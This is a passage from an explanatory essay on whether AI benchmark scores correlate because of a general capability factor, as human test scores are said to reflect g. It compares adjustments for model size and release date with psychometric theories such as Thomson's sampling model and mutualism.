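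Most tables of benchmark results have gaps, and how researchers handle them can change the correlations. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, but half the models have no score on one of them. If a researcher fills the gaps with the average score, the correlation falls to about 0.49. If they fill each gap with a score predicted from the other benchmark, it rises to about 0.81. Epoch AI filled gaps in its component analysis using the five most similar models, which is closer to the second approach. Krakauer dropped every model with missing data, which avoided estimating scores but left only 19 models.

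### Are the correlations stronger than in people?

In the samples studied so far, AI benchmark scores correlate more strongly with each other than people's test scores do. The average correlation was 0.56 for Burnell and colleagues and 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac, and the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues report imply about 0.75. Ilić and Gignac put the usual average for people at 0.45 to 0.50. If scores are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.73 means that two tests rank a random pair of AI systems in the same order 76% of the time, compared with 65 to 67% for a random pair of people.

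Measurement error explains part of the gap. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had a median reliability of 0.97, so chance had little effect on the scores. The Wechsler manual gives an average reliability of 0.88 for the test's parts, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. If we apply Spearman's correction with a reliability of 0.75, the average correlation for humans rises to between 0.60 and 0.67. With a reliability of 0.97, the average for machines rises only from 0.73 to 0.75.

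The machine tests were also more alike, since they all used text. The verbal parts of the Wechsler test are a fairer comparison, and they correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Correcting for measurement error raises this to 0.63 to 0.68 with the manual's reliability estimate, or 0.73 to 0.80 with the lower estimate. If the lower estimate is right, the machine figure is not unusual.

The percentages of variance explained are even harder to compare than the correlations. The 82% from Burnell and colleagues is the total for three factors, so it shouldn't be compared with the 40 to 50% that g explains in people. Ilić and Gignac's 66% is for a general factor, but the first principal component of the same table would explain at least 75%. Epoch AI's "about half" is for a first principal component, but it comes from a wider set of benchmarks with many missing scores filled in. Taken at face value, it is close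 to the 48% in the Wechsler table.

The samples also differ. Psychologists usually compare people of similar age or adjust scores for age. The models Ilić and Gignac studied ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 100 billion, which is more like testing a whole primary school together than one class.

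## AI correlations after removing model size and release date

Two unrelated skills will correlate across AI models if both improve every year. Suppose a model's maths score is the sum of a yearly trend and a maths component specific to that model, and its writing score is the sum of the same trend and an unrelated writing component. If the trend has a variance of 4 across models released over several years, and each component has a variance of 1, then each score has a variance of 5. The scores share 4 of that 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. The trend is the same for all models released on the same day, so among them the correlation is zero.

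A set of models from several years could therefore show a strong positive manifold for this reason alone. The average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, 0.73, is lower than the one in this example. Across 757 real models, capability correlates with release date at 0.88, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Two benchmarks that each correlated with release date at 0.88, and had nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at about 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88).

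To check how much of the positive correlation between benchmarks comes from newer and larger models scoring higher, researchers predict each score from the model's release date or size, subtract the prediction, and correlate the remainders, called residuals. If the residuals still correlate positively, models that do better than expected on one benchmark tend to do better than expected on others.

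### Removing size

To remove the effect of model size, Kearns used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which early language models did no better than the average human rater. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters. The share of variance that size explained ranged from 12% in a puzzle about who is lying to 52% in a task about choosing the funniest edit of a name. If the tasks correlated only because of size, no two of them could correlate much above 0.52.

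Removing model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. The remaining correlations are similar to those in the Wechsler table, which average 0.42.

Kearns also developed a "structured capabilities model", a form of factor analysis that uses each language model's size as well as its scores. It assumes that size partly determines a few hidden capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. It also allows for errors specific to each task and for scores that follow an S-shaped curve. In his data, ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while the new method found three large factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second includes judgements about meaning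 such as spotting sarcasm, and the third covers problems with many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size.

Kearns's own results suggest a different explanation. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as with size included. So the curve split up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. He also let the factors correlate, as Burnell and colleagues did, so they may still share a general dimension.

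The method's other gains are modest. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity, though fit alone got slightly worse. Kearns also held out one task at a time and predicted how the top fifth of language models would score on it. The method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

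### Removing the time trend

Krakauer controlled for release date instead. Using complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, he subtracted a straight-line time trend from the scores on each benchmark. The trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, with the lowest share for school maths problems and the highest for difficult science questions.

All ten correlations stayed positive. The highest was 0.90, between school maths and coding, and the lowest was 0.47, between school maths and the science questions. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation after adjustment was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before adjustment, but the 0.82 comes from a wider set of eight benchmarks. For the five that he adjusted, a first component of 90% implies an average of about 0.87, so model size and release date had inflated the correlations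 more than his comparison suggests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar fall in the first factor's share on newer models, from 74.5% to 59.6%, though its data are also compatible with no fall.

Krakauer also looked at models released closer together, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
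| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the general factor peaked while developers were all building larger models in much the same way, then weakened as they began to specialise. In the last period, models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 started to work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

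The samples are too small to show that reasoning models have created a second factor, or even that the first has weakened. The 64% comes from four models. If four models took four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain a little over 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period statistically.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also uncertain. A single correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96. Some of the 92% also probably still reflects the time trend. Krakauer argues that the trend can't explain the fall because it is negligible within a few months, but the period with the 92% figure lasted 13 months, and scores on competition maths in his data rose by about 34 percentage points a year.

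Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs between skills after removing the general factor. Without the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, each model's five residuals must add up to about zero. If the residuals have similar variances, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whether or not the skills trade off.

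After removing model size and release date, competition maths still correlated with difficult science at 0.59, and school maths with coding at 0.53. These pairs look like the group factors in human tests, though 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

### Near-copies of the same model

Besides size and release date, shared base models may inflate the correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard that Kearns used. Many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, a problem Hardy and colleagues call "pseudo-replication". Kearns reports that even his weakest correlation, 0.11, is statistically significant, but his calculation treats all 4,395 models as independent.

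Near-copies of a model can raise or lower the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks are uncorrelated among ordinary models, but half the sample consists of identical copies of one model that scores two standard deviations above the ordinary models' average on both. The correlation across the whole sample is then 0.67. If the copied model instead scores two standard deviations below that average on one of the benchmarks, the correlation is −0.67. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* therefore treats the base model as a confounder, an outside influence on all the scores, and controls for it.

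There is little sign that copies explain the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac got similar results whether they kept 591 models or 2,415. When Zhu merged different settings of the same model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89 and the first factor's share, before any date adjustment, rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Such a large change from removing seven rows suggests the percentage is unstable, but if copies had inflated it, merging them should have lowered it.

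### Shared data, leaked answers and tuning

Something that all language models have in common can't explain the differences between them. Krakauer suggests that correlations might arise because models learn from much the same internet text, but this could happen only if some models have learned more of that text than others, which would be a real difference in knowledge.

Leaked test answers raise correlations between benchmarks if the same models saw the answers to several of them. A leak that affects only one benchmark lowers its correlation with the rest. Zhu reports that dropping benchmarks flagged for leaked answers hardly changed one index's ranking of the models (the old and new rankings correlated at 0.998).

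Developers may also tune their models for the same famous tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. A complete table of scores from such announcements therefore has to rely on a few popular benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to prepare for. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks include maths, so some of the correlation between them comes from overlapping content.

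The correlations will be too high if some developers prepare thoroughly for every benchmark and others for none, and too low if each developer prepares for different benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) evened out the preparation by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it.

The rankings on different benchmarks then agreed more closely. Zhang and colleagues also report that the table of scores became "essentially rank one", meaning that each score is nearly the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similarly closer agreement between two maths benchmarks, using a method that needs no separate training data.

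So uneven preparation had been lowering the correlations between benchmarks. This is good evidence that tuning alone doesn't create the positive manifold, but it doesn't separate general ability from size, because larger models may learn more from the same training.

### What averages hide

Adjusting for model size and release date can't recover information lost when researchers averaged the scores. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, study how often a model succeeds when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Two models with the same average score can differ greatly on this measure.

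Two models can both average 50% on a test even if one has a 50% chance of success on every question and the other always answers the same half correctly and fails the rest. With three independent attempts per question, the first model will, on average, solve 87.5% of the questions at least once but only 12.5% all three times. The second will score 50% by either standard. The first is better for someone who can check the answers and try again, and the second is better for someone who needs to know which tasks are safe to hand over. Faghih and colleagues also found that making a model larger or having it reason more sometimes widens the range of questions it can answer but makes its success less repeatable.

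Averaging scores across benchmarks can also hide changes in specific skills, because gains in one partly offset losses in another. Hardy and colleagues separated a general factor from skills specific to each of six benchmarks. Training models to follow instructions was associated with large gains in the skill specific to an instruction-following test, and with less consistent losses in the skill specific to a test of reasoning about stories.

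They then ranked the models by the general factor, estimated with controls for noise such as differences between contributors. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. An average therefore separates strong models from weak ones reasonably well, but is a poor way to choose the very best.

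### Does adjustment remove the ability itself?

A good argument against adjusting the scores at all is that developers build larger models because they perform better, and newer models use better methods. If we adjusted people's lifting scores for muscle mass, the correlations between lifts would fall, but we wouldn't conclude that strength doesn't exist. Kearns's dominant factor may track model size because larger models are more capable.

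Release date also reflects real progress, as Zhu acknowledges. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives one estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about 20-fold each year, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 40. This estimate is rough because computation and algorithms improved at the same time. Some of the apparent progress may also come from training models on the kinds of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt adjusted for such training in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a 2025 paper from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and found that old and new models then improved with scale in the same way.

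A fall in the correlations doesn't show which view is right, because a general ability could exist even if adjusting for release date removed a correlation completely. Suppose one general ability now drives both the maths and writing scores, and each score also has some unrelated variation. The ability improves every year, but models released together all have the same level of it. If the ability contributes a variance of 4 to each score and the unrelated variation contributes 1, the scores correlate at 0.8 across years and at zero among models released together. Two unrelated skills produced the same correlations in the first example. A correlation that remains after the adjustment is more informative, because it shows that the benchmarks have something in common besides the trend.

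Psychologists make a similar choice when they adjust children's scores for age. Ten-year-olds can solve harder problems than six-year-olds, but IQ scores compare children of the same age because parents and teachers usually want to know how a child is doing for their age. Someone who needs a child to read instructions aloud would learn more from the unadjusted reading score.

Someone choosing between two current models needs correlations with the time trend removed, much as someone comparing two people of the same age and sex needs strength correlations with age and sex removed. Someone asking whether the whole field is becoming more capable should leave the trend in. A buyer has no reason to remove size, because models on sale today can differ greatly in size and an advantage that comes from size is still useful. Removing size makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether models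 differ in anything beyond scale.

Neither Kearns nor Krakauer removed the effects of both model size and release date. Kearns's models of equal size could have been released at different times, and Krakauer's data include three Claude 3 models of different sizes from the same release. Zhu removed the effects of both training computation and date for 58 models, which lowered the first factor's share by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when removing date alone. Zhu thinks this is probably because newer models also use more computation, so the two measures largely overlap.

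The correlations between tests remain positive after each adjustment, but they are weaker. In Krakauer's data, if we compare two models' scores relative to what their release dates predict, the model that does better at school maths also does better at coding about 86% of the time, and at difficult science questions about 66% of the time.

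## Theories of why test scores correlate

Test scores still correlate among people of the same age, and among AI models released at about the same time. Psychologists have argued for over a century about what causes the correlations in people. Some think that one general ability raises or lowers all of a person's scores. Others have shown, with algebra and simulations, that scores can correlate just as strongly without such an ability.

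### One general ability

In a 1927 book, Spearman suggested that test scores correlate because every mental task draws on the same supply of mental energy. In his theory, people with more energy do better at everything. Each task also uses its own "engine" in the brain, so someone with a good engine for music does better at music than their energy alone would allow.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, compared the brain to two electric motors running off one battery. The motors share no parts, and a fault in one doesn't affect the other, but both slow as the battery runs down. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, quotes the passage.

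Spearman never explained what the energy was. In *Thomson's "Bonds" or Spearman's "Energy"* (1987), Eysenck suggested that it might be the brain's consumption of glucose, which correlated with IQ at about 0.6 in two studies. He admitted that the samples were small and not random, and that they included too many people with dementia or other diseases.

Processing speed is a more familiar explanation, since a faster brain might do better at any task. According to The Psychologist, the time people take to make simple decisions correlates with intelligence at only −0.22 on average (negative because people with higher scores tend to take less time). But in a representative sample of 55-year-olds, the time to choose between four responses correlated with intelligence at −0.49. In a sample like that, the quicker of two randomly chosen people has the higher test score about 66% of the time.

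A correlation of −0.49 between reaction time and test scores is substantial, but too weak for speed to be the whole explanation. Two tests that each correlated with reaction time at −0.49, and had nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at 0.24. The average correlation in the Wechsler table is 0.42. Errors in measuring reaction times make the measured correlation weaker than the true one, but they would have to be large to explain the difference.

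If one general ability produces the correlations, researchers should eventually find a property of the brain that accounts for nearly all of them. Among people equal in that property, scores on different kinds of test would be almost unrelated. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists the candidates, which include working memory, brain size and the brain's capacity to rewire itself. There is good evidence that many of these matter, but psychologists haven't accepted any as the single cause. Jensen himself sometimes argued that g may not correspond to one process. The general ability might then be several properties that each affect the whole brain. This theory is more plausible than one based on mental energy, but it is also harder to refute.

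### Thomson's sampling theory

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson thought Spearman's correlations could be explained without a general ability. In his theory, the mind contains a huge number of small, independent elements, which he called "bonds". A bond might be inherited or learned. Each test uses a random share of the bonds, and scores on two tests correlate because some of the same bonds help with both.

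Suppose there are 1,000 independent, equally important elements. One test uses 600 of them, chosen at random, and another uses a random 400. About 40% of the first test's elements will also be in the second, so the tests should share about 240. Each score is the sum of its elements, so its variance is proportional to the number of elements it uses. The covariance of the two scores (the part of the variance they have in common) is proportional to the number of elements they share. The correlation is therefore about 240/√(600 × 400), or 0.49.

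In general, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of N elements, the expected correlation is

p₁p₂N/√(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

This equals √p₁ × √p₂, the pattern that a single general factor would produce, so factor analysis will find one here and give each test a loading equal to the square root of its share of the elements. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, gives an example of four tests that use 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6 of the elements. Their correlations range from 0.75 down to 0.41, and one general factor reproduces all six correlations exactly.

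Thomson had made the same point in 1916 with two nearly identical tables of correlations, one of which contained no general factor. Their correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and a researcher would have needed to test more than a thousand people to detect the difference.

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi repeated the exercise on a computer. He created 1,000 imaginary people, gave each of them 2,766 independent abilities and added up different combinations of them to make 11 test scores. The tests drew on a common pool of 500 abilities, plus others specific to one test. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. In a factor analysis, one factor still accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. That share was unusually large, and the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.

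Shalizi concedes that the simulated scores fit a single factor too well. Real tests such as the Wechsler also have group factors. Thomson's theory could explain these by dividing the elements into pools, so that verbal tests draw mostly on one and spatial tests on another, but it doesn't predict which pools there should be.

Dalliard also quotes several objections that Jensen raised to sampling theory. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must have many elements in common, yet the two tasks correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with arranging patterned blocks. Raven's pattern puzzles require almost no knowledge but tend to have high g loadings. Eysenck adds the example of a reaction-time test from a battery for US aircrew. Its average loading of 0.58 was the second highest in the battery, above reading comprehension and arithmetic. He thought it absurd that pressing the right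 button could use more of the mind than understanding a paragraph.

Thomson's defenders can reply that a task that looks simple may still use many elements. Nobody can count the elements, so this reply is hard to refute. But if a high correlation is the only evidence that two tests share many elements, the shared elements don't explain the correlation.

Brain damage is a more serious problem for sampling theory because the objection doesn't depend on counting the elements. In the example above, an injury that destroyed half of the first test's elements at random would also destroy about 120 of the second test's 400, or 30%. Yet some patients lose one ability almost completely and keep others that normally correlate with it. Sampling theory can explain this if the elements are specialised parts in different places in the brain, as Shalizi would prefer, because an injury could then hit the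 parts that only one of the tests uses.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory in a modern form and argued that test scores can't distinguish it from Spearman's. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, explains how to fit the model to data and estimate a person's ability. The two theories still fit test scores equally well, though they describe the brain very differently.

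In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes he began in 2010, Shalizi suggests that something other than correlations might distinguish Thomson's theory from Spearman's. His suggestion works only against a simpler theory than Spearman's, in which scores depend on one general factor and luck. Without luck, that theory would put people's scores on three tests on one line in three-dimensional space, whereas the scores could lie anywhere if the tests drew on thousands of elements. But Spearman's theory also gives each person a lasting specific ability for each test, which would scatter the scores off the line too.

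Tredoux (2025) objects in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's elements are "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces", because Thomson assumed that any element could help with any test. Tredoux is right that chance alone doesn't produce the correlations, since scores on different tests would be uncorrelated if each element could help with only one test.

Spearman's and Thomson's theories differ on what it would take to raise all of a person's scores. If Spearman was right that there is one general ability, increasing the person's mental energy would be enough. If Thomson was right that there are a thousand independent elements, hundreds of them would have to be improved separately, because improving one would make almost no difference to any score.

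### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Biologists might find that lakes with cleaner water also have more kinds of fish and plants. They could explain this by interactions such as clean water helping plants grow and plants sheltering fish, without supposing that each lake has a general quality. In the theory of mutualism that van der Maas's team proposes, mental abilities start out unrelated in a child and then likewise help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn strategies for solving problems, and good strategies help a child use memory more efficiently.

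They describe the growth of each ability with an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the person's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is the ability's natural growth speed.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which might depend on the size or speed of the brain systems that it uses.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The symbol Σ means that we add up the help from all the other abilities.

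The first part of the equation describes how an ability grows on its own. Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and stops when x reaches K. The second part adds the help from other abilities, which increases as they improve. Growth speeds and limits differ from person to person, but how strongly abilities help each other is the same for everyone.

To find where growth stops, we set dxᵢ/dt to zero. This gives

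xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever it gains from the others. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. The solution is then

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05

With mutual help, the abilities finish at four times their limits on average. The limits are uncorrelated, but a high limit for one ability also raises the other 15, so any two abilities correlate at 0.51. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and found correlations close to 0.5. They got almost the same result from a model in which the abilities didn't help each other but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if a general ability set them. Factor analysis produced a single general factor in both simulations.

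Small amounts of help are enough if there are many abilities. If there were only two, each helping the other by the same 0.05, their correlation would be 0.10. The positive manifold also remains if some abilities compete with each other, for example for a person's time. Van der Maas and colleagues still found mostly positive correlations when about one in five of the effects were harmful. When they made abilities of the same kind help one another more (0.08) than abilities of different kinds (0.02), they got group factors with a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

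Van der Maas and colleagues argue that the sum of the limits is not a general ability, even though it predicts everyone's scores very well, because two people can have the same sum for different reasons. For example, one may have an exceptional memory and the other a gift for language. If they are right, researchers would not find a part or property of the brain that all high scorers share.

Unlike the other theories, mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability will speed up the later growth of others. It also predicts that correlations will be weak in infancy and get stronger as abilities interact. In one study, tests of babies aged 7 and 12 months did correlate much less than tests of older children. But infant tests are very different from later ones and probably less accurate, which would weaken their correlations under any theory.

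Other developmental evidence is less useful than it seems. The model reproduces the finding that test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, but van der Maas and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their simulation without mutual help. They could also make the correlations change with age in very different ways by adjusting the strength and variety of the help, so a wide range of findings would fit the model.

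They raised the amount of help from 0.05 to 0.065 to get a general factor that appears early and then stays stable, which they considered the safest reading of the evidence. By the formula above, the abilities would then finish at 40 times their limits and correlate with each other at 0.99, far more strongly than real tests do. A more realistic model might avoid this, but the simple version can't match both the timing and the size of the correlations.

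Bartholomew and colleagues doubt that mutualism has any clear advantage over Thomson's theory, which also produces a general factor from independent causes. Mutualism's main advantage is probably that psychologists can check directly whether one ability helps another grow. They can follow children for years and see whether those with larger vocabularies at one age gain more in reasoning by the next, whereas nobody knows how to observe one of Thomson's elements.

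### Process overlap theory

Tredoux also objects that recruiting extra elements isn't enough to solve a hard problem, because something has to put the steps in order and combine the results. In process overlap theory, this control is the main reason test scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway (2019), who first proposed the theory in 2016, agree with Thomson that each test uses several processes and that different tests share some of them, but they don't think the sharing is random. Most demanding tests use executive processes, such as holding information in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between goals. Each test also uses processes specific to its type, such as verbal or spatial ones.

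Process overlap theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In Thomson's theory, the elements add up, so a person with many good ones can make up for a few bad ones. In process overlap theory, the executive processes act as a bottleneck, so other strengths can't make up for a weakness in them. For example, someone who loses track of a word problem halfway through will get it wrong, however well they read.

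A simple model of this multiplies the success rates of the processes. If a person's executive processes succeed on half of the questions and their verbal processes on 90%, they will answer about 45% correctly. Raising the verbal rate to 100% adds only five percentage points, whereas raising the executive rate to 100% doubles the score.

A bottleneck would explain why correlations are weaker among high scorers. Suppose that each test also requires its own specific step, which always succeeds for half of the people and succeeds 60% of the time for the other half, with the halves drawn independently for each test. If executive processes succeed 30% of the time for half of a group and 70% for the rest, scores on two tests correlate at 0.69. In a group with rates of 90% and 98%, the correlation is 0.03. The difference in underlying executive ability is the same in both groups if the success rate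 rises with ability along an S-shaped curve like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index. But executive processes rarely fail in the stronger group, so most mistakes come from the specific steps.

Real correlations fall much less than in this example. Among the Irish schoolchildren, they dropped only from about 0.34 to 0.26, and some of that drop may come from tests that were too easy for the high scorers.

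The theory also predicts that the tests with the highest g loadings will be those that place the heaviest demands on executive processes, whatever their subject. Kovacs and Conway point out that fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, is almost indistinguishable from g in statistical analyses. It is also the broad ability that best predicts the others. Repeating digits backwards, which requires people to rearrange what they remember, has a higher g loading than repeating them forwards. This helps explain Jensen's puzzle of why the two tasks are only moderately related.

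Even Shalizi thinks that if g corresponds to anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity. A defender of general ability could reply that a set of processes used by nearly every hard test is a general ability. That dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether memory, attention and switching are separate processes. If a person can be good at one and bad at another, no single quantity underlies them, but if they always rise and fall together, Kovacs and Conway have found the common cause that Spearman could not identify.

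### Is g a myth?

Shalizi uses Thomson's theory to show that factor analysis can't establish that a general ability exists. A mind made up of thousands of independent abilities that simply add up would produce the same evidence that psychologists cite for a general ability. Shalizi doesn't believe the mind works this way, and he accepts that a general ability may exist. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is.

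He thinks the same problem affects the genetic argument that g must be real if it is heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the differences between people. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, but adding the two numbers would give a heritable quantity that means nothing. Thomson's model also produces a heritable g if its independent elements are heritable.

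The best-known reply is Dalliard's, which first addresses Shalizi's claim that tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Dalliard points out that some psychologists tried to design tests without a general factor and failed. The psychologists who designed the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine broad abilities. Its 29 tests still all correlated positively with one another, from 0.05 to 0.73, and most loaded more heavily on g than on the ability they were meant to measure.

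Dalliard also cites a study of 27 tasks that Jean Piaget devised to study how children's thinking develops, not to rank them. Among 150 children, the tasks had loadings of 0.32 to 0.80 on a general factor. The sample included unusually many children with mild intellectual disabilities, which probably raised the correlations. Together with the school grades and varied online tasks described earlier, these results make it very unlikely that test designers created the positive manifold.

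Dalliard's second complaint is that Shalizi ignores evidence from outside the tests. Some of this evidence is about how well g predicts school and job performance, but even excellent predictions wouldn't explain why test scores correlate. The genetic evidence is more relevant. Dalliard quotes a 2004 review which found that genetic correlations between mental abilities are close to 1. A genetic correlation measures how much the genetic influences on two traits overlap, regardless of how strong those influences are.

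If that figure is right, it is a problem for the simplest versions of sampling and mutualism. If all the elements or limits are independent and equally heritable, the genetic correlation between two tests should equal the ordinary correlation, which is around 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues had a similar problem explaining why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. They had to assume weak genetic correlations between the limits, which they admitted undermines the idea of their model.

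A genetic correlation near 1 between abilities wouldn't show that there is a single general ability. Many genes could each affect cell growth throughout the brain. The same genes would then influence every ability, even if no mental capacity linked those abilities.

Finally, Dalliard argues that g would still be real even if Thomson were right, just as height is real even though it is the sum of the lengths of many bones. The comparison supports g as a summary of people's abilities, since people do differ along a dimension that we can measure and use, but it is weaker support for g as a cause. Height doesn't make a person's leg bones long, and if g is only a sum of separate abilities, it doesn't make anyone good at algebra.

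The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Shalizi shows that a general factor doesn't prove there is a general cause, but he acknowledges that he hasn't ruled one out. His title is misleading, because many readers will take it to mean that the correlations are an illusion. Dalliard shows that the correlations are real and widespread, but also leaves their cause open by granting that sampling or mutualism might be true.

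### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

The same question is simpler for AI models, because developers know a good deal about what went into each one. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

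In the "contingent" world, a model's abilities are separate, and a developer has to do different work to improve each one. The scores still correlate because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities. The common cause is then the developer's budget and skill, not anything inside the model. Shalizi describes a human equivalent, in which verbal and spatial abilities could depend on different genes and parts of the brain but still correlate because some children have better food and schools. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's surroundings.

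The two worlds lead to different expectations:

| Situation | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark tests a skill that no developer has trained for | A model's overall ability predicts its score | Overall ability predicts little |
| Developers stop paying to improve one skill | It keeps improving with the rest | It stops improving |
| Developers spend equal amounts on different models | Models better at maths are still usually better at writing | More spending on maths leaves less for writing |

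The last comparison isn't clean, because an unusually good team could do better at every skill even in the contingent world.

Burnham finds examples of both worlds in the history of AI. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Developers have recently spent heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if improving one ability improved them all. Burnham regards this spending as better evidence for the contingent world than the pattern he found in Claude's scores. But he adds that such training might also help with other tasks, in which case the spending would fit either world.

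To find out, he suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model's training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones may exaggerate how often general capability fails to carry over.

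Reality is probably somewhere between the deep and contingent worlds. Training on code might help a model with maths but not with recognising objects in pictures, much as van der Maas and colleagues suppose that some human abilities help each other more than others do. Forecasts depend on which world is closer to reality. In the deep world, progress in a few areas would bring progress in the rest without separate work on them. In the contingent world, models could still improve at almost everything, but Burnham expects this to last only as long as developers can afford the data and computing power for each skill.

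### Does a summary need the right theory?

How well one number summarises a table of test scores depends on the correlations between the scores, whatever causes those correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues produced correlations of about 0.5 among 16 abilities both with and without a common cause. In both cases, the first principal component accounts for about 53% of the variance, so people's overall scores predict their individual scores equally well.

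Prediction doesn't need a cause either, as long as conditions stay the same. Shalizi imagines combining people's IQ, physical fitness and attractiveness into one score. He guesses it would predict success in life better than IQ does, although it would be silly to think the score caused anything. The choice of theory matters when someone wants to predict performance on a very different kind of task, or after a change in how people learn or developers train models. It matters most to anyone trying to raise the scores. A school that believed in mutualism might teach vocabulary in the hope of improving reasoning, while one that believed in Thomson's theory would expect vocabulary lessons to improve only the tests that used what the children had learned.

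## How well one score predicts other performance

A general score is more useful if it predicts results that nobody used to calculate it. When the new result is just another test of the same kind, the correlations already determine how good the prediction will be. If every pair of tests correlates at r, the average of m tests predicts this share of the variance in one more:

mr²/(1 + (m − 1)r)

The parts of the Wechsler test correlate at 0.42 on average, so people's average scores on ten parts should predict about 37% of the variance in their scores on the eleventh. Each added part improves the prediction by less, because the share of variance predicted can't exceed the average correlation, which here is 42%.

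Performance in exams and jobs also depends on effort, teaching and luck, so researchers have to follow people over time to find out how well a general score predicts it.

### School results

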